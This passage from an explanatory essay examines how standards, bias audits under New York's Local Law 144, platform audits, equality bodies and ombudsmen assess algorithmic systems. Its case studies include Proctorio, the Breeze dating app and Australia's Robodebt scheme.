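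The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with a similar problem in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). An Irish builder had used crushed stone under a youth centre in Dublin, and the floors cracked because the stone contained pyrite, which swells. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court of Justice held that the standard was part of EU law, so it could interpret the text. But it also held that an Irish court applying the ordinary law on the sale of goods was not bound to presume that stone meeting the standard was fit for use. By analogy, an employment court could read the software firm's declaration and still find indirect discrimination. The analogy is strong, but the case concerned an older law on construction products, and nobody has yet tested the analogy under the AI Act.

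The firm's test results may not hold in use if the supermarket sets a different cut-off from the one tested or recruits for different jobs.

Compliance with the standard would therefore justify concluding only that the provider had used a recognised method and that an authority would have to show what was wrong with the result. The bias profile could still be very useful to an adjudicator, because it would record which groups the firm thought were at risk, which metric it preferred and how large a gap it was willing to accept before it saw the results. At present, a complainant would usually have to work this out from outside the firm.

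### Who writes the standards

Critics say a technical committee should not decide how many more qualified women than men a hiring tool may miss. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) to letting standards bodies define ethical values or fundamental rights. *Standardised bias?*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, questions both the legitimacy and the feasibility of setting standards for bias.

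The Commission replies that turning law into technical specifications requires industry expertise, that the committee works by consensus, and that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. Industry expertise helps with questions such as how to estimate an error rate from a small sample, but engineers know no more than anyone else about how large a gap between men and women Europe should tolerate.

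The bias draft mostly avoids the problem by letting each provider decide how much disparity to accept. No private committee sets the limit for all of Europe, but the companies that the law is supposed to restrain set their own, which is hardly an improvement if BEUC's concern is democratic control.

Critics also say that industry dominates the drafting. *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports a count of JTC 21 members by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Of the 143 members counted, 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. The Commission, however, cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

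The two claims may conflict less than they seem to. The questionnaire probably missed some members, and the majority it found combines four quite different groups, so civil society could still be a small minority. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the committee's online platform shows only which national institute appointed each expert, and even the Commission has no official figures on whom the members work for.

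Civil society does have some influence. A small-business association leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps fund this participation with grants averaging €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC for their work on all kinds of standards. The failed enquiry in January 2026 suggests that the national votes are more than a formality.

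Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to hold the committee to rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, including rules on conflicts of interest. The Commission answered that such rules would shut out companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a fair objection to excluding people with an interest, but publishing who employs them would not exclude anyone.

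The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year. On 25 November 2026, she found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews finished standards, but suggested ways it could encourage more openness in drafting them.

### Who can read them

Standards institutes sell their texts. DIN charged at least €149.80 for the draft of EN 18286. But after *James Elliott*, a cited standard is part of EU law, which people ordinarily expect to read for free.

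Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, used this argument when they asked the Commission for copies of standards on toy safety. The Commission refused, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling because an "overriding public interest" justified disclosure, as Euronews (2024) reported. The decision threatens an important source of income for the standards bodies, which is a problem if Europe wants them to keep doing the work. But that is a better reason to fund them in some other way than to charge people to read rules that affect them.

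The Commission now accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. On that view, anyone should have been able to request EN 18286 since its citation in October 2026. The Commission does not extend this to drafts and committee minutes, arguing that they have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Court has not settled that point. The European Ombudsman wrote to the Commission in April 2026 that the judges took no position on minutes or lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The rejected applicant therefore has a good claim to see the standard on quality management, but a much weaker claim to see how the committee is deciding what to require on bias while its draft can still change.

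## Audit firms: what an audit opinion establishes

EU law lets most makers of hiring tools assess their own products, so a rejected applicant who wants an outside check may have to rely on an audit firm. What the firm's opinion establishes depends on the question its client asked.

The client can ask an auditor whether the CV tool meets fixed criteria, such as women passing at no less than 80% of men's rate between January and March. Two competent auditors with the same data should reach the same answer, but neither will notice a problem that the criteria leave out.

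An open-ended investigation starts from a suspicion, for example that the tool penalises parents. The investigator might submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a six-year career gap and discover the ten-point penalty. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, because somebody else might have thought of a better test.

The client can also order a review of processes, such as how the software firm tests new versions and handles complaints. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is based on this kind of review.

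### How much an opinion can support

An opinion holds only for the audit's scope, meaning the version of the tool, cut-off, jobs, period and groups that the auditor examined.

The auditor's access determines what she can learn within that scope. With a spreadsheet of scores and applicants' sex, she can compare men's and women's pass rates but can't explain any difference. If she can run the tool, she can change one line of a CV and see whether the score changes. To find out why the model penalises career breaks, she may need the training data. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or the inner workings of its software.

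An auditor must be independent enough to report a bad result. One who helped design the tool would be judging her own work, and one who hopes to sell the software firm other services has a reason to soften her findings.

Audit opinions differ in their level of assurance, which is how much confidence the auditor's work justifies. Accountants who give "reasonable assurance" gather enough evidence to state that a company complied. Those who give "limited assurance" do less work and state only that they noticed nothing to suggest the company didn't comply. Accountants can also carry out calculations the client specifies and report the results without giving an opinion.

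### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. It took effect in July 2023, and Wright and colleagues describe it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. These duties fall on the deployer because the city has power over local employers but not over software firms based elsewhere. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

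For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group selected. For a tool that scores them, she calculates the share of each group that scores above the median score for the whole sample. She uses these rates to calculate impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law does not require figures on age, disability or pregnancy.

The median can be a poor substitute for the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to manage the supermarket's stores, and the median score is 55. If 52 men and 48 women score above it, the impact ratio for women is 0.92. But the supermarket rejects everyone below 70, and 40 men and 22 women reach that score, so the ratio at the actual cut-off is 0.55. If the auditor treats the CV tool as a scoring tool, the supermarket can publish 0.92 as its impact ratio.

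It could also publish 0.55 and keep using the tool, because the law sets no pass mark. (The outside reviewer of Meta's adverts, by contrast, had agreed numerical limits to check against.) Discrimination law still applies, and a rejected applicant could cite the ratio in a claim. But the audit is a set of required calculations, and the auditor need not give an opinion on whether the tool is fair. Illinois law is more direct. Since January 2026 it has treated the use of AI in employment decisions as a civil rights violation if the effect is discriminatory, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

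### The employer decides whether the law applies

New York's law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three situations that count: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other factors.

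Suppose the supermarket chooses store managers by CV score, references and a written test. The law applies if the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but not if each counts for a third, even though the software is identical and an applicant with a low score may miss out on the job either way. Outsiders normally can't see the weights, and Wright and colleagues found no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool is exempt.

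Their study measured what a job seeker could see about five months after the law took effect. A team of 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (about 5%) and 13 notices to candidates (about 3%). The researchers did not conclude that the roughly 95% of employers without a published report were breaking the law. Such an employer might have no such tool, consider its tool exempt or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have commissioned an audit and decided to hide the result. Some employers may have put reports where the students didn't find them, or sent notices only by email.

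Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether an employer's missing audit is a breach. A study like theirs can count the employers that visibly comply, but not those that break the law.

Published results probably also look better than unpublished ones, because an employer that expects a bad ratio can avoid publishing it by deciding that its tool is exempt. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for non-compliance at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more.

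### What 116 audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. This took six researchers hundreds of hours, partly because the city kept no public register and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one kind of position. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published any.

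In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. This can be consistent with the smaller collection studied by Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8, because a full audit contains up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of audits with all 23 would contain at least one that was. Ratios within an audit are not independent, but one low ratio among 23 is still weaker evidence than it may appear, especially if it concerns a small group.

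The low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by combinations of race and sex, not from comparing all men with all women. As far as the figures can be trusted, this is mildly reassuring for a woman who suspects sex discrimination.

The figures have a serious weakness, however. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants, and in several these people far outnumbered the ones whose details were available. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could change the results. If x people have unknown details and all of them belong to one group, the group's true selection rate lies within these limits:

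selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

"Selected" and "applicants" count only the people known to belong to the group. The lower limit is for the case where the tool rejected everyone whose group is unknown, and the upper limit is for the case where it selected them all. Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

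Suppose an audit reports that a tool selected 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. Another 500 applicants did not state their sex. If all 500 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 270 / 1,500 = 18% and the ratio 0.60. If the tool instead selected all 500, the women's rate would be about 51% and the ratio 1.71.

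In the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. This is a worst case, and the researchers accept that the missing people are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed that these people had the same mix of sex and race as everybody else, the share fell to 28%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools were biased. But if the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.71, a published 0.90 does not give the applicant a good reason to withdraw her complaint.

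### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and made test calls to the city's 311 complaints line. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of DCI, which sells bias audits. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received two complaints about tools covered by the law in that period.

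The department had also looked at 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results.

The comptroller was auditing the department, not deciding cases against employers, so the 17 potential violations are not findings that companies broke the law. One company could also account for several of them. The sample included only companies that had published something, so it does not show how many others should have done so.

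The department's lack of expertise probably explains part of the difference. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap. The city's technology office could have helped, but the comptroller found that the department did not consult that office when deciding on potential violations and did not use its own formal enforcement workbook.

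Sources disagree about the department's powers. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate without a complaint. According to Timko and Schmidt, the comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely attempts it.

The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor the annual deadlines and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the comptroller had identified, though it did not rule out reviewing some of them.

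Since then the city has become much more willing to confront companies, though so far mainly over other matters. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in early 2026. In May he listed the department's recent enforcement actions (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*), which involved delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, employment agencies and a used car dealer, among others, but none of them was under Local Law 144. He also reported that the department had 561 authorised posts, the most in its history, but had filled only 409. In August the Washington Legal Foundation still wrote that enforcement of the hiring law could become stricter if the department carried out the comptroller's recommendations.

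By the autumn the department was paying more attention to AI. Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026). In November WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) named algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. A bill that Hoodline reported in May would create an office with an online complaint portal.

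### Does a clean audit show that a tool is fair?

Some companies conclude far more from these audits than the law requires the audits to establish. Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor that said its audit ensured no bias could influence its screening, although the public version did not appear to include the number of applicants in each group. The supermarket would similarly be concluding too much if it told the woman who scored 64 that the tool is fair because no ratio in its audit was below 0.8.

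The ratios might not be accurate, even apart from the missing applicants. Some published selection rates did not match the numbers in the same table. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the law requires. The usual cause was disagreement about which groups could serve as the comparison.

An accurate ratio may describe other employers' hiring. The law lets auditors pool historical data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the tool selected 1,600 of 4,000 men and 1,560 of 4,000 women who applied elsewhere. At the supermarket, it selected 40 of 100 men and 22 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.55. Pooling all these applicants gives a ratio of 0.96, so the supermarket's own results have almost no effect on the figure it publishes. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data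 came from the employer that posted the audit. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue tools contained results that probably came from the same analyses.

If historical data are too scarce, an auditor may use test data instead, and 16% of the reports relied on test data. One way to make these data was to generate applicants' scores at random. An audit that uses random scores will tend to find very little bias, however the tool treats real applicants.

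Even if the auditor used only the supermarket's applicants, knew everyone's sex and calculated the ratio at the real cut-off, the ratio measures only one kind of fairness, demographic parity, and averages over everyone in a group. Suppose 40 of 100 men pass, along with 30 of 50 women without a career break and 10 of 50 women with one. The impact ratio is 1.0, but women who took a break pass at a third of the rate of women who didn't, which is the penalty the rejected applicant is complaining about.

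An audit of the tool alone also doesn't cover how recruiters use its results. Recruiters might invite most of the men who pass but few of the women, or they might still consider good candidates whom the tool marked down, and the audit's figures would be the same either way.

So the supermarket's conclusion doesn't follow from a clean audit. Such an audit would still be good evidence against a claim that the tool selects far fewer women than men, if it covered the supermarket's own applicants at its real cut-off and had little missing data. If the same audit found a low ratio, that would help the applicant, but the supermarket could answer that chance or a genuine job requirement explained it. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 is a sensible middle position. Courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, but the use of an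 automated tool is no defence, according to the Washington Legal Foundation.

### Auditors whose clients pay them

Under Local Law 144, the auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the outcome of the audit. But the employer can choose and pay the auditor, who may want to be hired again next year. Both can improve the result without falsifying anything through the choice of data. Gerchick and colleagues cite a warning about "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors choose the data or the model that produces the best-looking figures.

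There is some evidence that auditors have been lenient. One auditor graded tools as "passed" on various standards, even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. This doesn't prove favouritism, because a client with a bad result may have fixed the tool or kept the audit private.

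Auditors can reply that accountants are also paid by the companies they audit, and few people think this makes every set of accounts worthless. Gerchick and colleagues summarise another team's research, in which bias auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law's vagueness would let bad actors choose convenient figures. Some auditors have said publicly that these audits are not complete evaluations of a tool, and some have proposed stricter requirements. Timko and Schmidt think better enforcement could give employers clearer expectations, though their firm would presumably also gain business from it.

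The auditors are right that much of the fault lies with the law. It is unfair to blame an auditor for using the median when the rules require it. But the rules did not require anyone to generate random scores, or to present results from test data on a dashboard with every result in green for "clear", as another report did. The comparison with accountancy also weakens the auditors' case, because accountants have common standards, licences they can lose and inspectors who re-examine their work, whereas New York's bias auditors had a city department that found one problem in 32 companies.

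Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register of audits, permanent copies of old ones, and a standard format that includes the tool's version and the dates of the data. These changes would make it much easier for outsiders to spot an overly favorable audit, though they would not change who pays for audits.

### Audits of large platforms and AI developers

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates auditors of online platforms more closely. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Under Article 37, the auditor may not have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises.

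The auditor must also reach a conclusion, unlike a bias auditor in New York. Her opinion on compliance is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and the Commission's detailed rules require it to rest on reasonable assurance. If the opinion is anything other than "positive", she recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry them out or why it won't. The company must eventually publish both the auditor's report and its own, though it may remove confidential information.

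Under Article 37, auditors still face the difficulty of turning a broad duty into a test. They can easily check whether a platform offers a complaints form, but the Act also requires platforms to assess "diligently" the risks they pose to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. No numerical threshold defines diligence. On such duties, a positive opinion may mean mainly that the company followed a reasonable process. The opinion also doesn't bind the European Commission, which can still find a breach.

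Outside audits of companies that develop the most capable AI models are newer and mostly voluntary. METR, a non-profit research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 for dangerous capabilities before its release in August 2025. METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurances about how the company had trained the model, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before it was published. METR disclosed both conditions, so readers could allow for them.

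Legislators have been cautious about making such audits compulsory. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but the legislature dropped a plan for annual independent audits. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, committing developers that sign it to use independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions such as when they can't find a qualified one. In January 2026 AVERI, a new non-profit institute for AI auditing, proposed a scale of assurance levels, from short audits of a single system to continuous checks that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

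These audits mostly concern severe dangers, such as help with making weapons, and they examine a model or its developer. If the software firm had built its CV tool on GPT-5, METR's report would provide no evidence of how the supermarket's cut-off affects women.

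## Ombudsmen and equality bodies: recommendations and opinions

A rejected applicant is unlikely to pay for an audit, but she may be able to complain to an ombudsman or an equality body for free. Ombudsmen mostly handle complaints about public authorities. When they uphold one, they usually find maladministration, meaning poor administration such as long delays, misleading letters, missing reasons or disregard of relevant evidence. An authority can commit maladministration without breaking any law. An equality body applies discrimination law, so its findings of discrimination are closer to a court's. It finds discrimination when a practice has put someone at a disadvantage because of a protected characteristic and the organisation has no adequate justification.

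Suppose a city council used the CV tool and took seven months to answer a complaint about it. An ombudsman could criticise the delay even if the tool treated men and women alike. An equality body would look into the penalty for career breaks, even if the council had replied promptly. The woman who scored 64 is complaining about a supermarket, which most ombudsmen have no power to investigate, so she needs the equality body.

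### What these bodies can demand

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates Australia's federal agencies. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights gives opinions on discrimination. France's Défenseur des droits does both jobs. Complaints to all three are free and don't require a lawyer.

| | Commonwealth Ombudsman | Netherlands Institute for Human Rights | Défenseur des droits |
|---|---|---|---|
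| Who can start a case | People with a complaint about a federal agency, or the Ombudsman | People who suspect discrimination, or a company asking about its own practice | Users of public services and people who suspect discrimination, among others |
| Evidence | Can require agencies to supply documents, including legal advice | Asks both sides for evidence and can shift the burden of proof | Can obtain information from public authorities and private companies |
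| Outcome | Recommendations | Advisory opinion | Mediation, recommendations, or observations to a court |
| Penalties | None | None | Can propose a fine for criminal discrimination, which a prosecutor must approve |

If an organisation ignores a recommendation from France's Défenseur des droits, the Défenseur can set a deadline for compliance and then publish a report naming the organisation. Some equality bodies have stronger powers. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, for example, can prohibit a practice and threaten a fine if it continues.

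Most complaints never reach a formal finding. The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) counts 165,011 complaints and enquiries in 2025 but only 268 formal decisions. The institution attempted mediation in 60,353 of the cases it closed, and 72% of those ended in a friendly settlement. A settlement is often what the complainant wants. But if the supermarket settles by giving the applicant an interview, nobody has ruled on the CV tool, and it can keep deducting points from other women.

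### Proctorio: a presumption that the university rebutted

Robin Pocornie, a bioinformatics student at VU Amsterdam, took her exams at home in 2020–21 because of the pandemic. To prevent cheating, the university used Proctorio, a program that checked the webcam picture for a face before showing the questions. Pocornie, who is black, repeatedly got messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark". Several times she had to log in again during an exam, and she ended up working with a lamp shining in her face.

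The Institute's interim opinion of December 2022 shifted the burden of proof to VU. Its press release, republished as PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), explains why. VU agreed that Proctorio had inconvenienced Pocornie on some occasions, and academic research showed that face detection generally works less well on darker skin. Such research doesn't prove anything about a particular program, but the Institute accepted it because Pocornie had no effective way to examine Proctorio, and the Court of Justice of the EU allows claimants in that position to rely on more general data.

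VU first responded that it had asked the supplier, which denied any discrimination and cited a study by an outside firm. The study was confidential, so the Institute could not check it. VU also offered login records, but these were incomplete and did not sufficiently compare Pocornie with other students. The Institute gave VU ten weeks to provide better evidence.

VU then submitted a statistical analysis, written by one of its own professors according to Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023). In October 2023 the Institute concluded that Pocornie had not had more trouble than other students and that her skin colour had not caused the trouble she did have. She took longer to get through the checks in one exam and had to restart, but the Institute put this down to other things, such as a poor internet connection or her glasses, according to Times Higher Education's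 *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023).

The evidence about causes matters much more than the comparison with other students. Suppose a face check fails at least once for 30% of light-skinned students and 75% of dark-skinned ones. A dark-skinned student with one failure looks ordinary, because nearly a third of her light-skinned classmates had a failure too. But if the check had worked as well for dark-skinned students as for light-skinned ones, 60% of the dark-skinned students who had a failure would have had none. So a student's record can look ordinary even when the program is badly biased. VU needed to show that something else had gone wrong in Pocornie's case, and the Institute believed that VU had done so.

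Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, had reviewed the professor's analysis for Pocornie's supporters and argued that it did not prove the software was free of discrimination. It also criticised the Institute for looking at her case in isolation. That criticism is fair if the question is whether Proctorio discriminates, but the Institute did not claim to answer that question, and its opinion left open that Proctorio or similar software could discriminate in other situations. A university that cites the opinion as proof that Proctorio is fair would make the same mistake as a company that overstates its audit.

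The Institute also did not blame VU for not testing the software beforehand, because the university had relied on Proctorio's assurances under pressure from the pandemic. A supermarket that had months to choose a hiring tool would have a much weaker excuse.

Pocornie won on one point, which was that VU had waited seven months before dealing with her complaint. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023) reports that the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) describes the delay more mildly as a lack of sufficient care. The university apologised and promised to review its complaints procedures and reconsider whether it could use remote exams responsibly.

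### Breeze: a company that reported itself

Breeze is a Dutch dating app with about 30,000 active users a month. It shows each user only a few profiles a day, so people whom its algorithm rarely recommends have little chance of a date. In a survey, some users said they saw too little ethnic diversity. Breeze investigated and came to suspect that the app was showing dark-skinned people less often than light-skinned people. It asked the Institute whether it was allowed to correct the algorithm.

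The app doesn't ask about ethnicity, and the algorithm has no access to users' photographs. It predicts matches from profile texts and from whom people have liked before. Breeze admitted that it did not know exactly how the algorithm arrived at its predictions. It thought dark-skinned users might get fewer likes because most users were light-skinned and people often prefer partners of their own ethnicity. The algorithm would then show dark-skinned users less often because it favours popular profiles.

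In its September 2023 opinion, the Institute held that users may have ethnic preferences in dating but that Breeze may not amplify them. Showing dark-skinned people less often was indirect rather than direct discrimination, because the algorithm had no information about ethnicity. Breeze had offered no justification, so the Institute said the company was both allowed and required to prevent this effect. Correcting the algorithm would give dark-skinned users a more equal position, not a privileged one, so it would not count as positive discrimination.

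That last point is useful to any company that worries about getting into trouble for repairing a biased system. In *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) point out that the finding about Breeze's own algorithm has much less evidence behind it. They note that the Institute accepted Breeze's assumptions without citing research or asking for statistics. They think it is plausible that the app put dark-skinned users at a disadvantage, but that only a statistical analysis could establish this.

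Even if it did, the practice may have been lawful. Breeze could have argued that finding good matches is a legitimate aim, that the algorithm achieves it and that no less harmful method was available. The Institute did not consider whether this defence would work, because Breeze had not asked it to. Its opinion therefore doesn't establish that Breeze broke the law.

De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius also find the rule against amplifying preferences unclear, because the Institute did not say whether an app may reproduce them. Suppose light-skinned users get a like 20% of the times the app shows their profiles, and dark-skinned users 16%. If the app shows each profile 100 times, a light-skinned user gets 20 likes and a dark-skinned user gets 16. If it shows profiles in proportion to their popularity, the light-skinned user still appears 100 times, but the dark-skinned user appears 80 times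 and gets about 13 likes. The gap in likes grows from four to about seven, yet the developer could say that the app merely reproduces users' preferences.

Breeze would also have trouble checking whether a repair had worked, because the GDPR generally prohibits companies from using data on ethnicity. Breeze could ask for consent, but the users who agreed might not be typical. The EU AI Act allows some use of such data to correct bias in high-risk systems, but dating apps are not on the high-risk list. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest reducing the algorithm's preference for popular profiles, which needs no data on ethnicity, though they say researchers still have to show that this works for dating.

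### Robodebt: an inquiry that missed the main question

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the hardest test so far of what an ombudsman can do about an automated system. It involved no machine learning. The Department of Human Services used a simple rule to look for people who had under-reported their wages while on benefits:

suspected under-reporting = annual income / 26 − income reported for the fortnight

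The system divided annual income from the tax office by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, to get a fortnightly average. The department asked people to explain any difference. If they did not reply, or left gaps in their answers, the system filled in the average and calculated a debt from it.

The average is right only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she has no income. Her annual income is A$26,000, which the rule averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. It therefore counts A$13,000 as undeclared income from her time on benefits.

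The department's own guidelines already warned that averaging could produce incorrect debts and allowed it only as a last resort. Under the old manual process, staff investigated about 20,000 cases a year and could require employers to hand over payroll records. The new system left the people concerned to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held six years earlier. The department expected to handle about 783,000 cases in 2016–17.

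Complaints rose sharply after the full launch in September 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an inquiry in January 2017. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), the acting Ombudsman's report published that April, criticised many aspects of how the department had treated people. The department's letters did not explain averaging and left out the helpline number. It was unreasonable to expect people to find very old payslips when the department had stronger powers to get them. The department had also never estimated how many debts were too high. It accepted all eight of Glenn's recommendations.

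Glenn's case studies suggested a deeper problem. One man, a security guard who had worked irregular shifts, said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. He confirmed the tax office's annual figure because it was correct, and received a debt of A$3,777.43, which the department later reduced to zero. Glenn lists five people's debts before and after reassessment, and their total fell from about A$16,200 to A$1,200. These five were not typical, because people with wrong debts are more likely to complain, but their cases were a good reason to test a random sample, as Glenn suggested the department do.

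He was nevertheless satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". This is a very weak kind of accuracy, because the information might be only an annual total. He was also reassured that about 20% of the people whom the department contacted owed nothing, much the same share as under the manual process. But that figure covered people who had given an explanation, so it did not include false debts among people who never replied, whose income the new system averaged.

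### What the report left undecided

Glenn explained that the law tested people's income fortnight by fortnight, but he did not decide whether an annual average could lawfully prove a debt. He also wrote that the system's rules "accurately capture the legislative and policy requirements". In context, this referred to how the software handled different kinds of pay, such as leave and allowances, but readers could easily take it as approval of the whole scheme.

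Officials had made the legal question harder for the Ombudsman to answer. The Ombudsman used statutory powers to request documents, including legal advice, but the department withheld some of them, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The Ombudsman eventually received this advice, but with a false explanation that the proposal had since changed.

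The deception doesn't fully excuse the Ombudsman's inquiry. According to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023), Glenn testified that he still had doubts about the department's advice and should have referred it to a tribunal. A draft of his report raised questions about legality, but the final version did not. The royal commission, a public inquiry into the scheme in 2022 and 2023, criticised him for not seeking outside legal advice. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the commission said his report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy".

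In a follow-up in April 2019, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced "significant progress" on the eight recommendations. The letters and the website had improved, but the department was still using averages to raise debts.

In November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the Federal Court declared with the government's consent that a demand for payment from one woman was invalid, because the information behind it could not establish that she owed the money. The ruling covered only her debt, but the same objection applied to every debt based on averaging alone. The Solicitor-General had advised the government two months earlier that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone, and later cancelled the earlier ones and promised refunds. By then the scheme had recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according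 to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*.

The royal commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt had been flawed from the outset, did not calculate income by the method the law required, and often produced inaccurate results. The Australian Government's *Government Response* quotes the commission's summary that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found, on the balance of probabilities, that Serena Wilson, a former senior official, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. The commission did not refer her to prosecutors, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence could not establish an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

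Parliament has since passed a law, in force from 15 February 2025, that requires officials to assist the Ombudsman's investigations and widens its access to records. The law also creates an offence to enforce these provisions. It should make documents harder to withhold, but it would not have made Glenn answer the legal question.

### Is a free opinion worth having?

The best argument for these bodies is that people use them. Glenn's office received 331 complaints about Robodebt in the five months to March 2017, but few people would hire a lawyer over a debt of A$3,777, let alone over trouble logging in to an exam. The office began its inquiry about four months after Robodebt's full launch, almost three years before the court orders.

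Ombudsmen also apply broad standards. A claimant could not easily have sued over a missing telephone number, but Glenn could criticise the omission, and the department fixed it. In Robodebt, however, this breadth also made it easier to avoid the main question, which was whether the debts were lawful. An ombudsman can write a long and useful report about confusing letters without answering that question. A judge hearing a challenge to one of the debts would have found it much harder to avoid.

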